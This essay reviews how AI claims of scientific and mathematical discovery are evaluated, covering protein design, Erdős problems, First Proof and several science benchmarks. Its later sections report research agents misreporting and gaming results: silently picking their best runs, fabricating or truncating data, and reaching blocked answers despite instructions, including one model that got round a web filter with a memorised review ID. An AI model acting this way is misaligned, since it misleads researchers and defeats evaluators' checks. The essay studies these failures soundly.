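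According to a footnote, Anthropic left out a sixteenth target, the mature form of a protein called GDF-8, because it clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the measurements inconclusive. That seems a fair reason, because the test couldn't show whether the designs worked. A stricter count would include it as a failure, making the result 14 out of 16.

Anthropic compares Claude's hit rates with a typical 10 to 15%, which it calculated from a public database of designs by many groups working on different targets, so this is only a rough comparison between Claude and people. The result for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, is more informative because it compares designs for one target. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 40%, against 3.7% for the entrants in a public competition, and its top-ranked design bound better than the winner out of 245. However,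 the competitors may not have had thousands of GPU-hours available.

Most of the targets are standard and have a large literature. Claude had internet access and a collection of papers, so it could have learned from earlier successes, as a human designer would. Anthropic tried to limit this problem by including two proteins from recent competitions and requiring Claude to check that all its designs were original. It also published its experimental data and computer models of the designs, so others can repeat the check.

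People contributed more than the phrase "minimal human involvement" suggests, though Anthropic discloses what they did. They wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), which could hold a lot of expert knowledge. They then approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the proteins, but gave no scientific advice. Anthropic published the prompt, so a protein designer can judge how much of the work it already contained.

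The same announcement contains a second demonstration, which covers a single routine sample. Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files and processed them to show the compound's hydrogen atoms and its purity. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The two analyses ran at the same time and took 23 and 19 minutes, whereas the laboratory's report arrived after four days. But according to the laboratory's records, hands-on processing took only about two minutes for each spectrum of the hydrogen atoms, so most of the four days was probably waiting. At one point Claude reported that four peaks had disappeared when only two had, and then corrected itself. The correction is encouraging, but one sample isn't enough to tell how often Claude would miss such a mistake.

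### Claims in mathematics

Mathematicians can often check a proof without a laboratory, but a correct proof can still be wrongly announced as new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that lists them, said the post badly misrepresented what had happened. He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

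Checking the proofs wouldn't have exposed this error, because the proofs were correct. GPT-5 had found existing proofs rather than writing new ones. This was still useful, and there would have been little to object to if OpenAI had announced it as a good literature search. Solutions can sit for decades in obscure journals, under different terminology, and a model that finds them saves mathematicians from solving the same problem twice.

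In September 2026, OpenAI made a far bigger claim, that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether solutions to the equations describing how fluids move always stay smooth in three dimensions or can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. When Anthropic announced ART later that month, SMARTmania noted that OpenAI's solution had not yet been peer reviewed. The Irish Times reports that a leading mathematician had been using OpenAI's models to work towards a solution for some time, which raised the same kind of worry as Mestre's.

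Mathematicians can at least check the proof line by line without knowing where its ideas came from, though a proof of this importance takes a long time to check. Even if the proof is correct, they can't tell who deserves the credit, or how much the model did on its own, without knowing what material the model had been given.

### Does the number of attempts matter if the result is right?

Companies have a good defence against demands to know about every failure, because a correct proof is correct whether it took one attempt or ten thousand. Likewise, a protein that binds RBX1 does so regardless of how many others didn't, and the repeats beside the ART gene would be there even if a hundred searches had missed them. Human scientists also fail many times before they succeed, and nobody dismisses a new drug because the chemists discarded thousands of compounds first.

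But this defence depends on the accuracy of the check. If a test sometimes passes things it shouldn't, more attempts produce more false successes. Suppose the binding test wrongly passed 1% of the designs that don't bind. With nearly a thousand such designs, about ten of the 354 reported binders would be false. Anthropic rightly plans further measurements to confirm its hit rates. ART's array is much less likely to be a chance result, because a long row of evenly spaced repeats is very unlikely to appear by accident, even among thousands of candidates. The idea that ART might edit genes has had no comparable test.

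Some results also take longer to check than others. In the protein campaign, the companies could test every design, but it can take a laboratory months to find out what even one of the candidate enzyme systems does.

Companies also use these results to make claims about their models, and the defence doesn't help with those claims. Yoon and colleagues offer ART as evidence that language models can find anomalies in sequence data on their own. It is good evidence that a model can do so at least once. But a biologist deciding whether to pay for a similar search of another enzyme family would learn more from the ten searches that missed the array than from the one that found it.

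## Studies that count every attempt

Few developers publish their failures alongside a discovery, as Anthropic did with the ten searches that missed ART. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the help people gave and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Tao writes the usual claim about AI and mathematics as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, manage some research tasks with some success rate. Two people can argue about whether AI can do mathematics without noticing that they have different tools, expenses, levels of supervision, tasks or success rates in mind.

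Counting every attempt is easiest in mathematics, because lists of unsolved problems are public and testers can choose the problems before they start.

### Sixty-eight hard Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, who objected in 2025 to OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems, has since built a test from Erdős problems with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. From the 652 problems still open on his website, Bloom picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, where a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This produced 68 conjectures.

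In *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), Adamczewski and Bloom reported giving five models one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt ended when the model settled the conjecture, spent $300 or reached 72 hours. The models could consult 476,000 mathematics papers but had no internet access or human help. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirmed that each proof proved the exact statement on the list.

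A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Epoch AI then ran Astra many more times on the same list, with bigger budgets and changes to the set-up. Across all runs, Astra settled five.

| Conjecture (number on Bloom's website) | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
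| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Both totals are correct. The total of two shows what Astra does with one try and $300 per problem, and how it compares with the other four models. The total of five is more useful for judging what Astra can ever do. That total resembles pass@k, although no single k applies because some conjectures got more attempts than others.

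The cost per success also depends on which attempts are counted. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per conjecture settled. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per conjecture settled. A company could also truthfully advertise that Astra had settled an open Erdős problem for $47.

Of the 192 attempts in the table, 14 succeeded, about 7%, but this average describes hardly any of the conjectures. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on numbers 74 and 126, and in none on the 56 others. We can't conclude that Astra can't settle those 56, because it made only about three attempts on each. If it could settle a conjecture a third of the time, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

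Even the total of two depended on a decision about prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so Epoch AI's software calculated its spending at Sol's prices. Astra's real prices turned out to be about twice as high, so the attempts that reached the $300 limit had spent $545 to $572. Astra had disproved conjecture 1 during this run, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that success because it exceeded the limit, which lowered the score from 4% to 3%. They acknowledge that Astra might have paced itself differently if it had seen its true remaining budget.

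The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find the right argument and then run out of money writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the prose version could cite.

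The list of unsolved conjectures is also shrinking quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the 68 conjectures, counted 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a release by OpenAI that month, which *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts at 722 papers on 372 open problems. A failed attempt in the benchmark was therefore poor evidence that a conjecture would stay unsolved. But 17 of 68 isn't a success rate comparable to Astra's two, because Epoch AI's page includes solutions by anyone, after any number of attempts and at any cost. We also can't calculate a success rate from the 372 without knowing how many problems OpenAI's model tried.

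### From 700 problems to five new solutions

Earlier in the year, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had tried a much larger and less selective list. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, they ran a system based on Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website marked as open. An AI check removed the answers that looked wrong. Human experts then graded the rest for correctness and searched the literature for earlier solutions.

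| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures tried | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate answers after the automated check | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates the experts could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Mathematically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct, and relevant to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

The automated check passed 137 wrong answers and 63 right ones. It may also have rejected correct answers to some of the other 488 conjectures. The experts graded only the candidates, so the 63 doesn't include any such answers.

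Fifty of the 63 correct answers didn't address the question Erdős meant to ask. This can happen when a problem's wording allows an unintended interpretation that is easy to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a similar shortfall in a study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose system settled nine of 353 Erdős statements written in Lean. Those nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved only four.

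Finally, eight of the 13 relevant answers were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how one of the Erdős problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved the same month, number 397, had been a question in the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The number of new results can also fall after publication, as people find more old papers. Feng and colleagues lowered their count to five about a week after first posting the study, when they reclassified one solution as a rediscovery.

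Someone told only that Gemini had solved five open problems wouldn't know that experts had to grade 40 answers for each problem solved. Gemini's 0.7% against Astra's 3% doesn't show that Gemini is worse, because the tests differed. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures for their difficulty, whereas the 700 problems included many that few people had ever tried, and the Gemini system didn't have to write its proofs in Lean.

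### First Proof

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by using problems that somebody has solved but not yet published. The answer is then known to exist, and a model can't have read it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such questions from their own research in *First Proof* (February 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time while anyone could try them.

We can't calculate success rates from that first batch, because the organisers didn't grade the answers or enforce any rules about human help. OpenAI disclosed that for some problems, people had selected the best of a few attempts to present. Its staff had also arranged an exchange between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style. The company admitted that the process wasn't as clean as a controlled evaluation.

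For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves, giving four systems ten new problems with a 24-hour limit and no human interaction (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty mathematicians refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them, and an answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers published the answers, the referees' reports, the costs and the systems' logs, including those for the failures.

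At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. As with Anthropic's 14 protein targets out of 15, a single success was enough. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' own account, reports that the run cost about $350 per problem. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine problems they analysed. The extra two solutions may well be worth the money to a mathematician who is stuck, but somebody with hundreds of problems might prefer the cheaper query.

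The four systems produced 39 answers instead of 40 because ProofCouncil lost its connection to OpenAI's servers on Problem 6 and never recovered. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which reproduces the gradings, keeps the missing answer in the denominator. In its additional runs of Astra, Epoch AI instead left out attempts that technical failures had cut short. Both choices are defensible, because a crash is weak evidence about a system's mathematical ability but still leaves the user without an answer.

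The ten problems weren't a random sample of mathematical research either. Before the test, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several ordinary models with a 30-minute limit, partly to weed out problems with a standard solution. They dropped two, and the ordinary models had solved none of the ten that remained. A mathematician with more routine questions might therefore see a higher success rate.

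Expert referees also caught faults that a right-or-wrong mark would not record. The systems tended to write out routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Several answers to Problem 2 borrowed wording, terms and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it.

### When the system chooses what to report

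In all these studies, people decided which results to publish. Some systems now run the experiments, choose which results to report and write the paper, so selective reporting can happen before any person sees the work.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle that couldn't have been in the underlying models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that either satisfies or breaks a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which rows satisfied the rule. Luo and colleagues then set up separate experiments to test for four kinds of bad practice.

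In the first test, each system was asked to choose four of 20 puzzle sets labeled with meaningless names. It could see the best previous score on each set but not how hard the set was. The systems tended to pick sets with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list.

To test whether the systems peeked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. A method that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the papers they wrote. The third experiment tested whether the systems report whichever measure of success makes their results look best. They showed no sign of this, though they sometimes replaced the measure the user had asked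 for, and the order of the measures in the instructions affected their choice.

The fourth experiment examined selective reporting, which Luo and colleagues call post-hoc selection bias. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal score to decide which ones go in the paper. Luo and colleagues found that this score favoured experiments that did well on the final test, even when their results on the training or validation data (the data for building and choosing between methods) were weak.

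Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 73% on average, and reporting that score would show an improvement that doesn't exist. The usual safeguard is to choose a version using the validation data and only then look at its test score.

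Readers can't easily detect this from the paper, which may describe the winning experiment with complete accuracy. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether pieces of research contained such faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, hardly better than chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

These were 2025 systems, but more recent agents have done something similar. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the improvement they claimed remained after the tester removed the effect of selection.

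In their own study, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 135 papers that nine agents had written on open research problems. A language model acting as judge had passed only 21 of them for integrity. The team traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. People tend to assume instead that the papers that failed contain invented results. An automated check that only looks for a number somewhere in the files would accept around nine in ten of these misplaced numbers.

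So the agents mostly misreported real results instead of inventing them. The four-in-five figure doesn't measure selective reporting, because an agent can copy from the wrong run by mistake. The judge's verdicts are also somewhat uncertain, since a second judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. Tracing numbers to their source won't catch the behaviour in InnovationEval, where the reported results were real. A reader needs a list of all the runs to catch that.

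Instructions can bias a result as well. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Each agent produced the result it was told to find, using choices about the data that an epidemiologist could defend.

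The two results disagree less than they appear to. The first agent found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D. The second agent's range of uncertainty, in the same units, runs from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. Still, someone who read only one of the analyses would get the wrong impression of how settled the question was. This single toy example shows that agents can produce such analyses on request, but not how often they do so unprompted.

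### What a demonstration should disclose

A developer could give readers most of what they need in a page:

- The problems it tried, and whether it fixed the list before it started. Solving 372 problems would mean one thing out of 400 and another out of 10,000.
- The number of attempts at each problem, including crashes, and any differences in the set-up between them.
- The rule for stopping. Suppose a model has a 5% success rate and a team keeps trying until it succeeds once. If many teams do this and each divides its one success by its number of attempts, their estimates will average about 16%.
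- The cost of all the attempts, as well as the cost of the successful one.
- What people did. This includes any hints they gave along the way, how many outputs they read and how they chose the ones to publish.
- What happened to the rejected outputs: how many were wrong, how many answered a different question, how many repeated known work and how many nobody checked. This last group can be large. Tao notes that sites such as Bloom's already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for many of them no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for the result.

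A rough count of attempts would be enough when a team can't give an exact one. Researchers change the prompt halfway through, or abandon a problem and return to it a week later, and afterwards they may not know how many times they tried. Readers would still learn far more from one sentence, such as "We did several hundred runs over a month, with changing prompts, and read about fifty of the outputs," than from no count at all.

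## Controlled tasks with known answers

The First Proof questions had known answers, but mathematicians had to referee every proof. Many other tests with known answers take less work to mark, so testers can run many attempts. Testers also give every system the same tools and budget. A failure normally means that the system couldn't do the task, though it can also mean that the answer key is wrong.

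### Building the test

Suppose a pharmaceutical laboratory wants to know whether a model can work out the structure of an unknown compound from its spectra, which are measurements of how the compound absorbs radiation or breaks into fragments. The laboratory first has to define this ability specifically enough to test. It could ask whether the model can give the exact structure of a small organic compound from three kinds of spectrum, since asking whether it can do chemistry is too vague.

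It then needs tasks from its real work, and the simplest way to get them is to draw 20 compounds at random from last year's notebooks. A chemist picking them might choose those with clean spectra, and the score would be too high for ordinary messy samples. As in First Proof, the answers should be unpublished. A second chemist should confirm each structure by another method.

Next, the laboratory fixes the prompt, tools, time and money for every attempt, as well as the marking rule. It should decide before seeing any outputs whether a structure with one atom in the wrong place earns half marks, because afterwards it will be tempting to pick the rule that gives the more interesting result. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know whether each came from the new model, an older one or a chemist.

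Chemists should attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. A model's score of 60% would be impressive if chemists scored 40%, but not if they scored 95%. Collecting this human baseline would take 200 hours if five chemists each spent two hours on each of 20 compounds, which may explain why several of the benchmarks below don't have one.

Finally, the laboratory runs the model several times on each compound. Here is a possible result with five runs each.

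| Number of compounds | Correct runs out of 5 | Correct runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | | 60 of 100 |

The model's mean accuracy is 60%, but it solved only nine of the 20 compounds (45%) in all five runs. It solved 16 (80%) at least once. The 60% is the relevant figure for a chemist who plans to ask once about each new compound. The 45% matters more to a chemist who can't check the answers, but even that may overstate the model's reliability, because a model with an 80% chance of solving a compound will get it right five times in a row about a third of the time.

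The laboratory also has to report the uncertainty in the 60%, which depends on what it wants to know. Five runs per compound are enough to estimate the model's average on these 20 compounds to within about six points. But the laboratory has only 20 examples from which to estimate how well the model would do on other compounds of the same kind, so the 95% range for that estimate is roughly 40% to 80%. More runs on the same compounds would barely narrow that range. Testing 100 compounds once each would narrow it to about 50% to 70% with the same number of runs, but without repeated runs on each compound, the laboratory would learn nothing about reliability.

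### Solved every time or once in a while

Anthropic's researchers followed most of these steps when they built a test of bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with computers. *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that experts wrote about real datasets, such as which gene researchers had switched off in a set of cells, or which virus had infected a patient. Each answer comes from a fact about the sample or experiment, sometimes confirmed by a separate laboratory test, so it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the data. The test can therefore include questions that no person can solve. The experts only had to show that the signal was in the data, which is much easier than finding it without knowing the answer.

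Up to five other experts then tried each question. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. In results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.4% of its attempts on the 76 solvable questions and 23.5% of its attempts on the 23 difficult ones. Claude Mythos Preview had the best score on the difficult questions, 30%.

Each model attempted every question five times, which also shows how repeatable its successes were. Of the solvable questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right in at least four of the five attempts. For difficult questions, that figure was only 44%, and it got another 44% right just once or twice. Someone who saw it answer a difficult question correctly would therefore have little idea whether it could do so again.

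These percentages for the difficult questions are based on very few cases, though. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 27 of its 115 attempts at them, and the published percentages fit only if those successes came from nine questions, of which it solved four reliably, four occasionally and one at a rate in between. Claude Mythos Preview wrote this analysis of the solve counts, and Anthropic's researcher thought it held up but was a little boring.

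Anthropic also says, correctly, that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on some of the difficult questions. But a question counts as difficult only if every expert failed it, so any success by Claude would count as outperforming them. The solvable questions are biased in the experts' favor, because at least one expert succeeded on each. A fairer comparison would be between the average expert's score and the average model attempt's score on all 99 questions.

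The results have some outside support. Genentech and Roche released CompBioBench, a similar test of 100 tasks, at about the same time, and Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions. Neither set of scores covers Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later in the year.

### Answering questions and doing projects

A model can do well on a field's questions and still be bad at its research, or the reverse. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. They collected 1,125 questions from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and grouped them into 43 scenarios, which are recurring research tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction. GPT-5 scored between 60% and 75% depending on the field, compared with 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. Scores varied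 much more across scenarios than across fields. GPT-5 got 85% on planning how to make a molecule, but 23% on working out a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra.

Song and colleagues then gave several models eight projects. In each, the model proposed candidates, a simulator or another program scored them, and the model used the scores to propose better ones.

In one project, the models did badly on ten questions about transition metal complexes, which are molecules with a metal atom at the centre. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, there was no question that all four leading models got right, and there were four that they all got wrong. Yet when GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find the complex whose electrons an electric field distorts most easily, each found the best of 1.37 million candidates within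 100 suggestions.

The opposite happened with retrosynthesis, which means planning a synthesis by working backwards from the target molecule. The models scored well on the questions but often failed to produce valid multistep routes, and none of them beat conventional software. The older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.

A likely explanation is that the simulator kept correcting the models in the first project, so they needed only a rough sense of which direction to try, but one impossible step ruins a synthesis. If a model got each step right 85% of the time, independently, it would get a whole five-step route right only 44% of the time. The evidence is fairly limited, since it comes from models from 2025, a single search method and, for the metal complexes, ten questions. Still, a laboratory that wants help with whole syntheses shouldn't choose a model by its score on questions about syntheses.

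A project can also have a known answer if somebody has already published the result. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took 30 papers on how language models behave and gave agents the research question and the data, but not the experimental design or result. In one task, agents investigate how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is near the start or the end.

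Another language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compares them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high F1 by making one safe claim, because 100% precision with 10% recall gives an F1 of only 18%. In tests run mainly in August 2025, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average, 46.7%, followed by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 at 41.9%.

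Agents did best when the question almost dictated the experiment, and much worse when they had to design a control. In one of the papers, researchers tested whether a patient's race changes a model's medical predictions. They removed every indication of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Claude Code scored zero on this task in all three runs, and so did OpenHands, an open-source agent, with GPT-5. A multiple-choice test might have missed this weakness, because an agent that can explain what a control is may still fail to use one.

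The results also varied a lot from run to run. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would give. These agents are more than a year old, so the test is a better guide to which parts of research are difficult than to what current agents can do.

### Ignored evidence

All of these tests mark the final answer, which an agent could reach by luck, or by guessing and then ignoring its own experiments. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what agents did along the way, in more than 25,000 runs on tasks from eight areas. Some tasks were workflows with a clear path, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a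 solution by adding chemicals and watching for colour changes, with a limited amount of sample.

The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the number of labelled runs as 619. In 68% of them, the agent ignored evidence at least once. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis it never tested, and in 26% it changed a belief because evidence contradicted it.

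The 26% is a share of all the labelled runs, though Science News presents it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence. An agent whose first idea was right had no reason to change it, so the rate among agents that met contradictory evidence must be higher, but we don't know by how much.

Ignoring evidence doesn't always lead to failure. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on workflow tasks, where they performed best, and in 60% of runs on tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they performed worst. Perhaps many of the ignored results in the workflows were routine checks that didn't matter. It would help to compare successful and failed runs on the same task, and to know how often human chemists ignore a result in their notes.

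The labels seem fairly reliable, even though Claude, one of the tested models, produced them. In a sample of 25 runs, they matched people's labels 95.7% of the time.

The agents were also inconsistent on the harder tasks. When they had to identify molecules from their spectra, or the ions in a solution, the chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. We would expect this if some of their correct answers were lucky guesses, but it doesn't prove that ignoring evidence caused the inconsistency.

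Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 is more encouraging. When that model was unsure of an answer in BioMysteryBench, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. Ríos-García and colleagues found several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7% of runs. Opus 4.6 is newer than all three of their models, so it may be better at this. But Anthropic supports its claim with a few chosen examples and doesn't report how often the model did this, so we can't tell how much better.

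### Keeping the answer out of reach

A test with a known answer is vulnerable to contamination, where the answer, or a close hint of it, is in the model's training data or in something the model can look up. FIRE-Bench is clearly at risk because all of its answers are in published papers. To check for contamination, Wang and colleagues compared scores on papers from before and after each model's training data ended. On tasks of medium difficulty, OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 44.5% on the older papers and 23.1% on the newer ones, as it might if it remembered some of the answers. On hard tasks, however, it scored 22.6% on the older papers and 31.0% on the newer ones. Each group had only five to seven papers, so the comparison can't rule out much. Wang and colleagues also read the agents' transcripts and found that none had searched for the original paper.

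Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built a benchmark called SciConBench from Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. The agent gets the question and has to write its own conclusion. The researchers tested agents on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. Agents with web access often went directly to the published review, even when instructed not to.

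The team therefore built a filter between the agents and the web. It blocks the review itself, anything published after it, and pages containing the word "Cochrane". The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the preprint first released in June 2026.

| System | No web access | Web access | Web access with the answer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
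| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest with and without the filter, but its score fell by a third when the filter blocked the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained a lot from web access, but lost nearly all of that gain with the filter on. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse searching the web with the filter on than answering from memory.

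Some of the drop may come from the filter blocking useful pages along with the answer, since many good medical papers mention Cochrane. When Jung and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 88% to 100% of the blocked results were correctly blocked, depending on the search tool, so overblocking probably explains only a small part of the drop. The filter can also let the answer through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a review's identification number, which it had memorized, to fetch the text from a database that the filter didn't cover, and the team had to close the gap.

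The score with full web access is more relevant to a doctor, who would want the model to find the Cochrane review if there is one. The score with the review blocked is more relevant to a researcher whose question nobody has reviewed yet. Even with full access, the systems left a lot out. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that many American clinicians use, scored 0.522, and 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. A single wrong statement can mislead a doctor who relies on it, but a long answer has many chances to contain one, so this percentage can be high even when few statements are wrong. If each conclusion made 20 statements, each with a 3.5% chance of contradicting the review, about half of all conclusions would contain a contradiction.

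Newer models do better. By autumn 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 0.411 with the answer blocked, but no model had scored above 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. The live dashboard, SciConBench (2026), tracks the newest model from each of seven developers. It uses a fixed set of reviews so that scores from different months are comparable, and each month it adds new reviews that the models can't have seen in training.

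### When the answer key is wrong

BioMysteryBench shows how hard it is to write questions without mistakes. The experts had to demonstrate that each dataset contained the answer, but when Anthropic examined the 27 questions that nobody on the panel had solved, it found that four were broken. Anthropic removed these impossible questions, which readers would otherwise have counted as failures of the models.

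Questions with errors in the answer key collect among the hardest, because even a perfect model is marked wrong on them. Song and colleagues picked the 86 questions that the leading models missed most often for a separate, harder test. Most models scored below 12% on it, and GPT-5-pro reached 22.4%. A panel had reviewed all 1,125 original questions, but if 3% of the answers were still wrong, about 34 questions would be affected. If most of those were among the 86, they would make up over a third of the harder test.

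The leading models also missed the same four of 22 questions on making metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. Song and colleagues think shared mistakes like these come from similar training data. They may be right, but errors in the answer key would also make the four models appear to share mistakes, so the key's answers to these questions are the first to check.

Sometimes there is no single right answer. Jung and colleagues asked two doctors whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or didn't support various statements, and the doctors agreed on only 69% of them. The language model that marks the full test agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, so it's a reasonable substitute for a doctor. But a system could lose marks for statements that another doctor would have accepted.

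This also makes it hard to know what a good score is. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers. A second team of experts reviewing the same studies independently would probably emphasise different points and score lower. Until someone tests this, we can't say how far GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411 is from an expert's score.

FIRE-Bench could have a similar problem if an agent discovered something true that the original paper had missed. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases and found that, depending on the agent, only 4.5% to 10.9% of the claims marked wrong were plausible alternatives. Most of the others contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question.

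### Do the tasks resemble research?

Even a test with a perfect answer key may not measure the ability its name suggests, which researchers call the problem of construct validity. In BioMysteryBench, for example, a model might have to identify the human organ a set of cells came from, which a biologist who collected the cells would already know. The task may still test skills that biologists need, such as recognising patterns of gene activity, but to confirm this, researchers would have to check whether models with higher scores are also more useful in real projects.

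*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that the ability being tested, the task and the scoring method often didn't match.

Brueckner and colleagues work at K-Dense, a company that runs an online research assistant for scientists. To avoid artificial tasks, they randomly selected 200 of their users' sessions and kept only the first message and its attached files from each. They dropped the 22 requests that at least one model refused and ran nine models on the remaining 178 in August 2026. The requests are often vague, and 70% come with files. All nine models scored lower on the longest quarter of the requests than on the shortest, which suggests that a benchmark of short, tidy questions would overstate their ability.

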